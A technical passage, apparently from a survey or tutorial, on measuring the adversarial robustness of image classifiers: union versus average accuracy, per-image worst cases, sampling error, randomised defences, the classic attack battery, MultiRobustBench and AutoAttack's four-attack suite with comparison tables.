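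| Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 38.2% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 only | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 43.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 only | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 46.7% | 0.4% |
| All three examples | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 63.0% | 49.9% |
| Most damaging example | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 63.4% | 52.4% |

The network trained on ℓ1 alone has a higher average robust accuracy across norms than the one trained on ℓ∞ alone, but an attacker who can choose the norm makes the ℓ1-trained network misclassify every image.

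The best union accuracy, 52.4%, is well below the 71.8% or more that each network trained on a single norm kept in its own norm. Without any trade-off between norms, one network could have reached 71.8% against the union. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 2000/255 in ℓ1, the best network had a union accuracy of 61.1% and an average of 64.1%. Tramèr and Boneh infer from such small gaps between union and average accuracy that most images are robust either to every kind of change they tested or to none.

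Maini and colleagues improved on both joint strategies by changing the attack used in training. At every step, their version of PGD tries one move in each norm and keeps the move that raises the loss most. With the same MNIST budgets, this gave a union accuracy of 58.4%, against 42.1% for the better of the two earlier strategies, which they retrained and tested themselves. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1, it gave 47.0% against 40.6%. The network that scored 40.6% was slightly better in ℓ2 (65.0% against 64.3%) and in ℓ1 (54.0% against 53.0%). Its union accuracy was lower because its ℓ∞ accuracy was only 42.5%, and union accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy in the weakest norm.

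Union accuracies from different papers are rarely comparable, because a model tested with fewer attacks or restarts has an unearned advantage. When Maini and colleagues tested their MNIST network without restarts, using attacks like those of Tramèr and Boneh, its union accuracy was 65.2%. A larger suite with ten restarts per attack reduced it to 58.4%. Restarts work like extra attacks under the per-image rule, and Maini and colleagues found that using up to ten lowered accuracy by 5 to 10% across their models.

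Union accuracy also covers only attackers who use one kind of change on each image. Tramèr and Boneh tested attackers who split their budget, for example by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed ℓ∞ change. They proved that splitting a budget between two norms gains nothing against a linear classifier, and on CIFAR-10 mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy much more, from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, even though these networks had been trained on both kinds of change.

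### Images that start out wrong and attacks that fail

Some papers leave out images that start out wrong, such as image 10, and report the attack's success rate on the rest. In the example, the suite breaks seven of the nine correctly classified images, a success rate of 78%. The two measures are related by

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate),

which here gives 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.2.

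Leaving out the images that a model misclassifies without an attack favours inaccurate models. A model with 60% clean and 30% robust accuracy would score 50% on the remaining images, while one with 90% clean and 40% robust accuracy would score only 44%, although the second model is more accurate both with and without an attack.

For minimum-norm attacks, Schott and colleagues and example code in the Foolbox documentation both use the usual distances of 0 for images that start out wrong and infinity for failed attacks. Schott and colleagues then keep the smallest distance for each image. With two attacks in the same norm and five images, the calculation looks like this:

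| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | ∞ | 0.4 |
| Attack B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smaller distance | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The evaluator has to combine the distances before taking the median. Choosing the lower of the two medians would give 0.4 and overstate the model's robustness, just as reporting the lowest accuracy under any single attack does.

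If the attacks fail on even one image, the mean distance is infinite, but the median stays finite as long as they break more than half of the images. The median is also the budget at which robust accuracy drops to 50%, so reporting it doesn't require choosing an ε. Schott and colleagues prefer the median for this reason and because a few extreme distances hardly affect it. However, it describes only one point on the robustness curve, while measures such as the area under the curve take many budgets into account.

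### Running the attacks in sequence

Once an attack has broken an image within the budget, no later attack can change that image's result. The evaluator can therefore run each attack only on the images that no earlier attack has broken. In the ten-image example, running all five attacks on the nine correctly classified images takes 45 runs. In sequence, FGSM runs on nine images, PGD on six, DeepFool on four, and Carlini–Wagner and the noise on three each, for a total of 25 runs. Skipping an image saves the most time with slow attacks such as Carlini–Wagner, so it makes sense to run the fast ones first.

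AutoAttack runs its attacks one after another, as *Less is more* describes. A copy of its code on Hugging Face uses a true-or-false flag to record whether each image is still unbroken.

For a deterministic model, the order of the attacks does not affect the final accuracy, apart from luck in the random starts. But it does affect how strong each attack appears. Carlini–Wagner breaks none of the three images that reach it in this sequence, but would break four of the nine if it ran first. The number of images an attack breaks late in a sequence measures only what it adds to the earlier attacks.

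That number is still a useful warning sign when a gradient-free attack runs after the gradient attacks in the same norm, because every image it breaks is one that they missed. Carlini and colleagues expect very few such images and advise evaluators to examine any they find, because a large number of them suggests gradient masking. Image 7 is not evidence of gradient masking, since the noise attack had an ℓ0 budget and the gradient attacks did not.

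Running attacks in sequence and skipping images that are already broken can overstate the smallest distance at which an image breaks. In the table of distances, attack A breaks image 4 at 0.9, but attack B breaks it at 0.2. An evaluator who skipped attack B after A succeeded would record 0.9 instead of 0.2. Measuring a whole robustness curve therefore requires running every attack on every image that the classifier labels correctly before any attack.

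### Sampling error

A different set of test images would give a somewhat different accuracy. For a robust accuracy R measured on n randomly chosen images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}$$

A robust accuracy of 50% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3 points in each direction. On the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.5 points. Many evaluators, including Maini et al. and Tramèr and Boneh, use 1,000 images because strong attacks are slow.

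Testing more images reduces only this error, not the overestimate that comes from weak attacks.

When an evaluator tests two models on separate samples of 1,000 images and both score near 50%, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 2.2 points. By that standard, the 2.5-point difference between Tramèr and Boneh's two joint strategies on MNIST could easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the 16 points that Maini and colleagues gained.

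Testing both models on the same images makes the comparison tighter. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, then cancel out, and only the others affect the difference. If b images survive only on model A and c only on model B, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, 450 survive the attacks on both models, 50 only on model A and 20 only on model B. Model A then has 50% robust accuracy and model B has 47%. Because both models were tested on the same images, the standard error of the 3-point difference is 0.8 points, less than a third of the difference. With separate samples, the standard error would be 2.2 points and the difference would be unconvincing. Readers can calculate the smaller standard error only if the evaluator publishes the results for individual images.

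### Randomised models and repeated tries

The per-image rule is unreliable when a defence adds fresh random noise to every query, because a single error may be due to the noise rather than the attack.

Suppose that such a model errs by chance on 5% of queries for every image, and that the attacks have no effect on it at all. Its accuracy on a single query is 95%. An evaluator who runs five attacks with four restarts each makes 20 tries per image and counts the image as broken after any error. The probability that an image survives is

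$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$$

The per-image worst case is therefore about 36%, and with 100 tries it would be 0.6%. Adding attacks can now push the figure far below the model's accuracy on a single query under attack, rather than bringing it closer.

Running attacks in sequence has the same problem, since an image that is misclassified once by chance is never tested again. In a proposed change to AutoAttack's code on GitHub (2024), a contributor points out that filtering images on a single evaluation inflates the attack success rate and keeps later attacks from finding better adversarial examples for the removed images. The contributor proposes evaluating each example several times and comparing the results.

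Croce and Hein reduce the bias by testing randomised models five times and choosing, for each image, the attack that does best on average. Some bias remains because an attack can do best by chance. With four attacks that have no effect and a 5% chance of error on each query, the expected measured accuracy is about 85% instead of 95%. The evaluator can remove this bias by choosing the adversarial example on one set of queries and measuring accuracy on a fresh set.

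Some real attackers can keep submitting the same input until the model makes a mistake. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) study such attackers in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If the model is right with probability p on each query, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. They tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Under repeated tries, smoothing with fresh noise for each query was always less robust than a version that reused the same noise, even with 100 copies per vote.

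If the attacker gets 20 tries, the correct robust accuracy in the example is 36%. The evaluator should then state the number of tries and report clean accuracy with the same number of tries. In the example, clean accuracy measured this way is also 36%, which shows that the adversarial changes did not lower accuracy any further.

Fixing a randomised model's random numbers makes it deterministic and the per-image rule valid again, but the result applies to a different model. Lucas and colleagues did this with DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Under Auto-PGD, the original defence kept 88% accuracy, a version that used the same noise on every query kept 67%, and one that alternated between two noise patterns kept 83%. The fixed-noise version may have scored lower because the attack could tailor its changes to that noise, or the original may have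 scored higher because its varying noise made the gradients less useful to the attack. The accuracies alone do not distinguish between these explanations, so the 67% is not a reliable estimate of how robust the randomised model is to a single try.

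## What the five attacks cover together and what they leave out

The per-image rule counts only the errors that at least one attack in the suite finds. Attacks that search in similar ways tend to find the same errors, so the coverage of the classic battery depends on how its five attacks differ.

| Attack | Usual norm | Access needed | Question asked | Loss used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ℓ∞ | Gradients | Is there an error within ε? | Cross-entropy |
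| PGD | ℓ∞ or ℓ2 | Gradients | Is there an error within ε? | Usually cross-entropy |
| DeepFool | ℓ2 | Gradients and logits | How far is the nearest error? | None; uses the predicted class's lead over each other class |
| Carlini–Wagner | ℓ2 | Gradients and logits | How far is the nearest error? | Distance plus the logit margin |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | ℓ0 or ℓ2 | Predicted label only | How little noise causes an error? | None |

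The five attacks cover three norms, two questions and several ways of measuring progress, but they vary much less in the access they require.

### Four attacks that can fail together

FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner all depend on how the logits change with each pixel. Because they use different losses, some faults that stop one attack don't stop another. For example, multiplying the logits by a large constant can stop FGSM and PGD, but not DeepFool or a Carlini–Wagner attack that searches over c. If the gradients of the logits are zero, changing the loss doesn't help.

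A developer can cause this simply by rounding the input. Suppose the two-input classifier rounds x1 and x2 to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before it computes the score. At (0.6, 0.35) the score is still 1.4, and the nearest error is about 0.26 away in ℓ2. But a tiny change to either input no longer affects the score, so both gradients are zero:

- FGSM leaves the point where it is.
- PGD never moves from its random start, which at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 is already an error only about 2% of the time.
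- DeepFool has to divide by a gradient of length zero.
- Carlini–Wagner has only the distance left to minimise, so it stays at the original point.

Salt-and-pepper noise still works, but its smallest successful change has a length of 0.6, more than twice the minimum. An evaluator who ran all five attacks would get a usable result only from this one, the weakest.

The four gradient attacks all fail if the model's gradients are useless, so running all four doesn't guard against this fault. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) includes both FGSM and PGD so as not to rely on a single attack. PGD makes up for the weakness of FGSM's single step, but FGSM is little more than the first step of PGD, and both depend on the same gradients. An attack adds diversity if it gets its information elsewhere, such as from the model's outputs or another network's gradients, but it also has to be strong enough to find errors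 with that information.

### A wider battery on six MNIST models

Schott and colleagues ran such a battery on the six MNIST models they also tested in ℓ0. They used the usual gradient attacks and versions that estimate gradients by changing one pixel at a time and measuring how the output responds. They also ran transfer attacks, which compute a change on a substitute network and apply it to the model under test, and the Latent Descent attack, which targets their own defence, ABS. For the models that round pixels, they computed gradients as if the rounding step were absent wherever the rest of the model allowed it.

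The table gives the accuracy left at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. FGM is the ℓ2 version of FGSM, BIM is the basic iterative method, and a dash means there is no result for that pairing.

| Attack, ℓ2 up to 1.5 | Ordinary | Rounded pixels | Nearest neighbour | Mądry | ABS, rounded | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 99.1% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Transfer | 14% | 38% | 90% | 94% | 86% | 94% |
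| Gaussian noise | 96% | 92% | 91% | 96% | 89% | 98% |
| Boundary Attack | 21% | 84% | 73% | 37% | 91% | 83% |
| Pointwise | 91% | 71% | 89% | 71% | 87% | 94% |
| FGM | 48% | 50% | – | 96% | – | – |
| FGM, estimated | 42% | 51% | 79% | 88% | 68% | 89% |
| DeepFool | 18% | 11% | – | 91% | – | – |
| DeepFool, estimated | 30% | 5% | 55% | 90% | 41% | 83% |
| BIM | 13% | 11% | – | 88% | – | – |
| BIM, estimated | 37% | 50% | 62% | 88% | 63% | 87% |
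| Latent Descent | – | – | – | – | 97% | 85% |
| All attacks | 8% | 3% | 53% | 35% | 39% | 80% |

In ℓ2, no gradient attack lowered the accuracy of Mądry's network below 88%, whether its gradients were exact or estimated. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label, lowered it to 37%, and all the attacks together lowered it to 35%. The pointwise attack, which Schott and colleagues designed for ℓ0, also caused more misclassifications in ℓ2 than any gradient attack did.

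An evaluator with only FGM, BIM, DeepFool and Gaussian noise would have reported a per-image worst case between 75% and 88%, depending on how much the four attacks overlapped. Adding the Carlini–Wagner attack would probably not have corrected the error, since that attack greatly overstated the robustness of an adversarially trained MNIST network in Brendel and colleagues' tests.

The median ℓ2 distance to an error was 1.4 for the network trained for ℓ∞, barely more than the 1.1 of the ordinary network. The evaluator would still have concluded that this training had also made the network robust in ℓ2, and would have taken the agreement between BIM and DeepFool as confirmation. Schott and colleagues point out that Mądry and colleagues had reported a median above 5.

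Some attacks beat the Boundary Attack on particular models. BIM was strongest on the ordinary network, and DeepFool with estimated gradients was strongest on the nearest-neighbour classifier and on both models with rounded pixels. Combining the attacks helped even on models where one of them was already strong. On the ordinary network, BIM alone reduced accuracy to 13%, and all the attacks together reduced it to 8%.

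At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the results look quite different. MIM is BIM with momentum.

| Attack, ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | Ordinary | Rounded pixels | Nearest neighbour | Mądry | ABS, rounded | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 0% | 85% | 78% | 92% | 88% | 73% |
| FGSM | 4% | 77% | – | 93% | – | – |
| FGSM, estimated | 21% | 71% | 68% | 89% | 85% | 34% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 74% | – | 90% | – | – |
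| DeepFool, estimated | 0% | 67% | 26% | 90% | 78% | 39% |
| BIM | 0% | 70% | – | 90% | – | – |
| BIM, estimated | 37% | 70% | 43% | 89% | 86% | 13% |
| MIM | 0% | 71% | – | 90% | – | – |
| MIM, estimated | 36% | 69% | 26% | 89% | 85% | 17% |
| All attacks | 0% | 64% | 22% | 88% | 77% | 8% |

Mądry's network kept an accuracy of between 89% and 93% under each of nine attacks, and 88% under all nine together. The attacks largely repeat one another, since eight of them follow exact or estimated gradients of the same model. Their agreement is no stronger evidence than the agreement in ℓ2, which turned out to be misleading. The 88% is more credible because the network was trained on adversarial examples in the same norm these attacks use, and because longer runs of PGD with many restarts gave nearly the same figure.

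ABS classifies an image by running its own optimisation, so it has no usable gradients. Without the attacks that estimate gradients, an evaluator would have had only the transfer attacks and would have reported 73% instead of 8%.

### The classic battery on a model with random dropout

Chen and colleagues ran all five classic attacks and three others on DDDM, a defence that uses dropout to switch off a random part of the network at each query. DDDM combines up to 25 of the resulting predictions and stops when one class reaches a probability of 99%. The researchers tried 25 combinations of training and testing dropout rates. The table gives their MNIST results for the undefended network, for DDDM with one fixed pair of rates, and for DDDM with the best pair for each attack.

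| Attack | Settings | Undefended | DDDM, fixed | DDDM, best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | – | 98.10% | 98.20% | 99.16% |
| FGSM | ε = 0.3 | 12.10% | 71.09% | 73.12% |
| PGD | ε = 0.3, 40 steps | 0.00% | 51.68% | 74.85% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | Up to 1,000 steps | 1.70% | 97.94% | 98.89% |
| DeepFool, ℓ2 | ε = 1.5, 50 steps | 42.70% | 92.30% | 95.04% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | ε = 10, 1,000 steps | 0.20% | 98.08% | 98.89% |
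| Uniform noise, ℓ∞ | ε = 0.3, 100 draws | 94.50% | 97.36% | 98.24% |
| Rotation and shift | Up to 30° and 3 pixels | 0.40% | 36.73% | 65.22% |
| Square Attack | ε = 0.3, 100 steps | 19.50% | 87.15% | 88.93% |

The last column uses different dropout rates against different attacks, so it does not describe any model that a developer could deploy. A developer has to fix the rates before the attacker chooses an attack. This matters even more on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under PGD was 68.46% with the rates that worked best against PGD, but 36.76% with the fixed pair.

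The fixed MNIST model has a mean accuracy of 79% over the eight attacks. If an attacker can choose among them, the model's accuracy is at most 36.73%, its accuracy under rotations and shifts. Chen and colleagues don't report its accuracy against the eight attacks combined. If the attacker can choose only among the classic five, the upper bound is 51.68%, the model's accuracy under PGD.

The results near 98% are the most suspicious in the table. Examples from Carlini–Wagner and salt-and-pepper noise tend to lie just across the decision boundary. Random dropout moves that boundary at every query, so the network may well classify the same image correctly when queried again. FGSM and PGD push further into the wrong class when they use their full perturbation budget, which may explain why their examples stayed misclassified more often.

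If the noise budget of 10 is an ℓ2 length, it is enough to erase most digits, which is also direct evidence that 98.08% is not the model's true robust accuracy. The random draws did not include such changes, or included ones that stopped working under fresh dropout. An attack designed for this defence would search for changes that cause misclassification under many dropout patterns at once.

### How recent papers report the battery

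Papers from 2025 and 2026 still run some of the classic attacks, usually reporting each in its own row, column or table. Sometimes reporting them separately loses almost no information. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that an undefended ResNet-50 has 81.48% clean accuracy, 17.09% under FGSM and 2.00% under ten-step PGD, both at ε = 0.1. The per-image worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if it withstands both attacks, must lie between 0% and 2%, so the PGD result is enough to conclude that the model is not robust at that budget. However, the budget is large, at about 25 colour levels.

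More often, the separate results are hard to compare because the attacks had unequal chances. Zarras, Kollarou and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the limits*, ran four of the five attacks on five kinds of network, repeated each run five times, and reported how far accuracy fell. Their MNIST results for three of the networks were:

| Attack | Settings | LeNet | Simple convolutional network | VGG11 |
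|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.2 | −11 points | −84 points | −4 points |
| PGD | ε = 0.1, 40 steps of 0.001 | −1 point | −86 points | −15 points |
| DeepFool | Up to 100 steps | −93 points | −72 points | −93 points |
| Carlini–Wagner | Up to 10 steps | −6 points | −86 points | −2 points |

Zarras and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to architecture, suggesting, for example, that LeNet's pooling layers reduce noise. The settings are at least as plausible a cause. Forty steps of 0.001 can move a pixel by at most 0.04, a fifth of what FGSM could do in one step. Carlini–Wagner had only ten steps, a tiny fraction of the number it normally uses. DeepFool, which had no limit on the size of its changes, ranked as the most effective attack. Zarras and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune the settings for each model and that DeepFool's changes were easier to see.

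*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* reports accuracies of 65.41% under FGSM, 81% under Carlini–Wagner and 83% under DeepFool for a network with a clean accuracy of 78.65%. An attack cannot raise robust accuracy above clean accuracy if images that start out wrong count as broken. This evaluation added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each test image before classification. On a CIFAR-10 image, such noise has an ℓ2 length of about 5.5, far more than DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner normally needs, so it can easily push an adversarial example back across the boundary. DeepFool can also move an image that starts out wrong to the correct label. The 81% and 83% therefore give little information about how close the nearest errors are. The paper's headline robust accuracy, 67.96%, refers to FGSM alone.

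John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, tested FGSM, PGD and random noise with budgets from 0.001 to 0.5, but reported only the lowest and highest accuracy for each attack. On MNIST, the lowest accuracy of their MobileNet was 10.22% under FGSM and 69.62% under PGD. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attack turn every image the same uniform grey, so no model can score above about 11%. If PGD also ran at that budget, it overstated robustness by nearly 60 points. On the same data, their ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 7.31% under random noise, well below its lowest accuracy under FGSM (36.94%) and PGD (31.89%), which points to faulty attacks or misleading gradients. Counting an image as correctly classified only if the model withstood all three attacks on it would have reduced these overestimates, because FGSM or the noise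 would have caused errors on images where PGD failed.

A single average can hide weaknesses that separate rows would show. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, rates models that predict medical outcomes with a weighted score that combines robustness to FGSM, resistance to a simplified boundary attack, protection against attacks that reveal who was in the training data, and the accuracy of the model's stated probabilities. With equal weights, a model with no robustness to FGSM could still score 75 out of 100. Eniolade takes the actual weights from his own earlier paper and says nobody has independently validated them.

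### What separate results are good for

There is still a fair case for publishing separate rows, because a developer cannot see from a combined figure what to repair. At the budgets Schott and colleagues chose, Mądry's network kept 88% accuracy in ℓ∞, 35% in ℓ2 and 0% in ℓ0. Its union accuracy is therefore 0%. That is the correct figure for an attacker who may use any of the three norms, but it hides the fact that the training worked in ℓ∞, the norm it was meant for. In the DDDM results, the row for rotations and shifts shows that random dropout protects much less against moving the image than against slightly changing its pixels.

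Reporting each attack's result separately can also reveal faults in the evaluation. In ℓ2, Mądry's network has 88% accuracy under BIM but 37% under the Boundary Attack, which suggests a problem with the network's gradients. The combined figure of 35% doesn't show this gap. Without separate tables for PGD, FGSM and noise, readers would also have no reason to suspect John and Behmanush's figures.

For either purpose, attacks in the same norm need the same budget and enough steps, and their combined result should appear in the same table as the individual results. Schott and colleagues report both, with each attack in its own row and the combined per-image result at the bottom.

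### Changes outside the battery

Even with perfect attacks, the classic battery would cover only a small part of what can go wrong.

None of the five attacks, in its usual form, minimises the ℓ1 norm. An ℓ1 budget lets an attacker concentrate a fixed total of change on a few pixels or spread it over many. Robustness to ℓ∞ changes does not reliably carry over to ℓ1 changes, as Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST results showed.

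Moving a white digit by one pixel leaves it readable but turns some black pixels white and some white pixels black. If 25 pixels flip, the change has an ℓ∞ size of 1 and an ℓ2 length of 5, far above the budgets of 0.3 and 1.5 that Schott and colleagues used. The rotation-and-shift attack in the DDDM paper needs no gradients, only a list of angles and shifts to try, and it made the undefended network misclassify nearly every image.

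A patch attack, such as putting a sticker on an object, completely changes one small region of the image. A 5-by-5 patch covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image. Salt-and-pepper noise can change as many pixels, but it scatters them, so it has practically no chance of producing a designed pattern in one place.

Natural corruptions such as fog, blur and sensor noise don't come from an attacker, so evaluators usually report average accuracy. Eniolade cites a 2019 benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, which showed that accuracy on clean data poorly predicts accuracy on altered images.

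### Average and worst case over 180 attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, measured how much such changes matter. They tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, which makes 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations. The nine types are:

- changes limited in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞
- shifts in colour
- small displacements of individual pixels (StAdv)
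- elastic distortions, which bend the image
- two kinds of change to the image's JPEG encoding
- changes limited by LPIPS, a distance that tries to match human perception

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across such different attacks, because a strong elastic distortion may be harder to withstand than a faint shift in colour. Dai and colleagues therefore trained ResNet-18 networks directly on each attack at each strength and used their accuracy as a reference. A defence's score against attack a is

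$$100\times\frac{\text{accuracy of the defence under } a}{\text{accuracy of the reference network trained on } a}$$

They then took either the average or the lowest of the 180 scores.

| Ranking | Best score | Clean accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 180 attacks | 67.76 | 88.87% |
| Lowest of 180 attacks | 3.30 | 72.47% |

The best model's lowest score was 3.30. Since the reference cannot exceed 100%, at least one attack left that model with at most 3.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. Every defence in the benchmark therefore did worse than guessing under at least one attack, and accuracy under the per-image worst case over all 180 could be no higher.

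The size of the gap depends partly on the benchmark's design. It compares each model with up to 180 specialists, and a single network may be unable to match them all. The models had also trained on few of the attacks; the leaders in either ranking had trained on at most 11.6% of them. The test is therefore a demanding measure of robustness to unfamiliar changes, but it does not show that the defences failed under the threat models they were built for. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, under a different set of attacks.

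Dai and colleagues found that StAdv and elastic distortions, which move pixels instead of recolouring them, were generally the hardest attacks to withstand. The highest average score of any model was 50.35 against StAdv and 38.48 against elastic distortions, and neither score came from the three models with the best overall averages.

The two rankings can move in opposite directions. When Dai and colleagues trained a network on LPIPS attacks for longer, its average score generally rose while its lowest score fell. Elastic distortions alone caused the fall, and the lowest score for every other type of attack improved. An evaluator who left out elastic distortions would have seen both measures improve and recommended longer training.

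The benchmark also brings back the problem of shared gradients by restricting which models it accepts. Because most of its attacks are white-box, Dai and colleagues accept only deterministic models with nonzero gradients and no optimisation loop inside the classifier. This would exclude DDDM, which uses random dropout, and ABS, which uses optimisation, although the choice of attacks made some of the largest differences for these kinds of model.

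## AutoAttack and how far it lowered reported robustness

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack in 2020 to remove the hand-chosen settings that cause many of the misleading results in recent papers. They had found that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines of Carlini and colleagues could contain poor evaluations, and they blamed the lack of a test that works on a new defence without tuning. They added that most papers relied only on PGD or weaker versions of it, such as FGSM. AutoAttack always runs the same four attacks with the same settings, and the evaluator supplies only the model, the images, the norm and the perturbation budget.

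### Four attacks with fixed settings

| Attack | Settings | What it is there to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 iterations | Errors on models with ordinary, usable gradients |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | Errors that cross-entropy misses, for example because the logits are very large |
| Targeted FAB | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | Errors that a search for the highest loss misses but a search for the nearest boundary finds |
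| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 queries | Errors on models with misleading gradients |

Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size. FAB and the Square Attack have few parameters, and Croce and Hein kept these the same for every model. An image that withstands every attack goes through 1,900 iterations of the gradient attacks and 5,000 further queries. Croce and Hein estimate that this is about as much computation as the defences' developers had used on average in their evaluations.

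The RobustBench documentation includes a short run of only the two versions of Auto-PGD on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model, by Carmon and colleagues, classifies 46 of the images correctly. The cross-entropy version makes it misclassify 19 of these, and the DLR version, run on the remaining 27, makes it misclassify one more, which leaves a robust accuracy of 52% (26 of 50). Croce and colleagues give 58% for an ordinary PGD attack on the same images. With all four attacks and the full test set of 10,000 images, the model's robust accuracy is 59.53%, so the 52% figure is low because the sample is small.

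### Why two of the attacks aim at chosen classes

An untargeted attack with a margin-based loss raises the score of whichever wrong class is currently closest to overtaking the correct one, even though that class may be unable to overtake it within the allowed perturbation. Suppose a classifier's input is a single number that an attacker may raise or lower by up to 1, and the correct class starts with a lead of 1 over class A and 2 over class B. Raising the input shrinks the lead over A to 0.2 at most. Lowering it shrinks the lead over B by 5 per unit, so B overtakes after a change of 0.4. An untargeted attack that starts at the unchanged input raises it, because A is the runner-up, and finds no error, while an attack aimed at B lowers the input and succeeds.

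AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unchanged image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. The limit of nine keeps the amount of computation from growing with the number of classes. This matters most for FAB, since its untargeted version needs a gradient for every class.

The DLR loss needed a small repair before it could take a target. Its usual denominator is the gap between the largest and the third-largest logit. If the target happens to be the third-placed class, the numerator is the same gap with its sign reversed, so the loss is always −1 and has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein therefore averaged the third and fourth logits:

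$$\text{targeted DLR}=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

With logits of 5, 3, 2 and 1 and the third class as the target, this gives −3/3.5, or about −0.86, and the value now changes with the logits.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in a hundred classes) and ImageNet, targeted Auto-PGD with DLR was stronger than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 models, and targeted FAB was stronger on 29 of 32. The largest gain was on a network by Kim and Wang, whose accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted DLR attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. The comparison was slightly uneven because the targeted attacks had nine runs and the untargeted ones five. On MNIST the untargeted versions were usually better, but Croce and Hein kept the targeted ones because the Square Attack was stronger than both there. They kept Auto-PGD with cross-entropy untargeted because that form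 is widely used and worked best on randomised models.

### The same models under a different suite

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, 43 of them trained for ℓ∞ robustness and 6 for ℓ2. They used the original weights where they could get them and otherwise retrained the model with its developers' code. Because the models, norms and budgets were those of the original papers, comparing the new results with the reported ones nearly isolates the effect of the choice of attacks. However, some papers had tested only a subset of the images, which can shift a result by a few points.

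AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than published for 48 of the 49 models. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8, with a median of about 4. The exception was a network by Qin and colleagues, whose robust accuracy was 52.81% as published and 52.84% under AutoAttack. They had run PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts, or up to 36,000 gradient steps per image.

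AutoAttack lowered some models' robust accuracy more than others', so the published figures did not rank the defences correctly. The table shows the four highest published results among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255.

| Network | Published | Rank | AutoAttack | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 1 | 36.45% | 17 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 2 | 26.93% | 22 |
| Carmon et al. | 62.5% | 3 | 59.53% | 1 |
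| Zhang and Wang | 60.6% | 4 | 36.64% | 16 |

Seven of the 25 models had published results above the 47.04% of Mądry's adversarially trained network, the standard point of comparison, but were less robust than that network under AutoAttack. Their published results would have led readers to mistake a decline in robustness for progress.

### Three networks in detail

| | Mądry et al. | Zhang and Wang | Pang et al. |
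|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 87.14% | 89.98% | 93.52% |
| Published robust accuracy | 47.04% | 60.6% | 31.4% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 64.42% | 89.48% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 44.28% | 37.29% | 0.00% |
| Targeted FAB | 44.75% | 38.48% | 0.00% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 59.12% | 35.82% |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | 36.64% | 0.00% |

On Mądry's network, the three gradient attacks give robust accuracies within half a percentage point of each other, and the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, is weaker. This pattern is normal for a model with usable gradients. The published robust accuracy was 3 points too high, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy alone would have removed most of the error.

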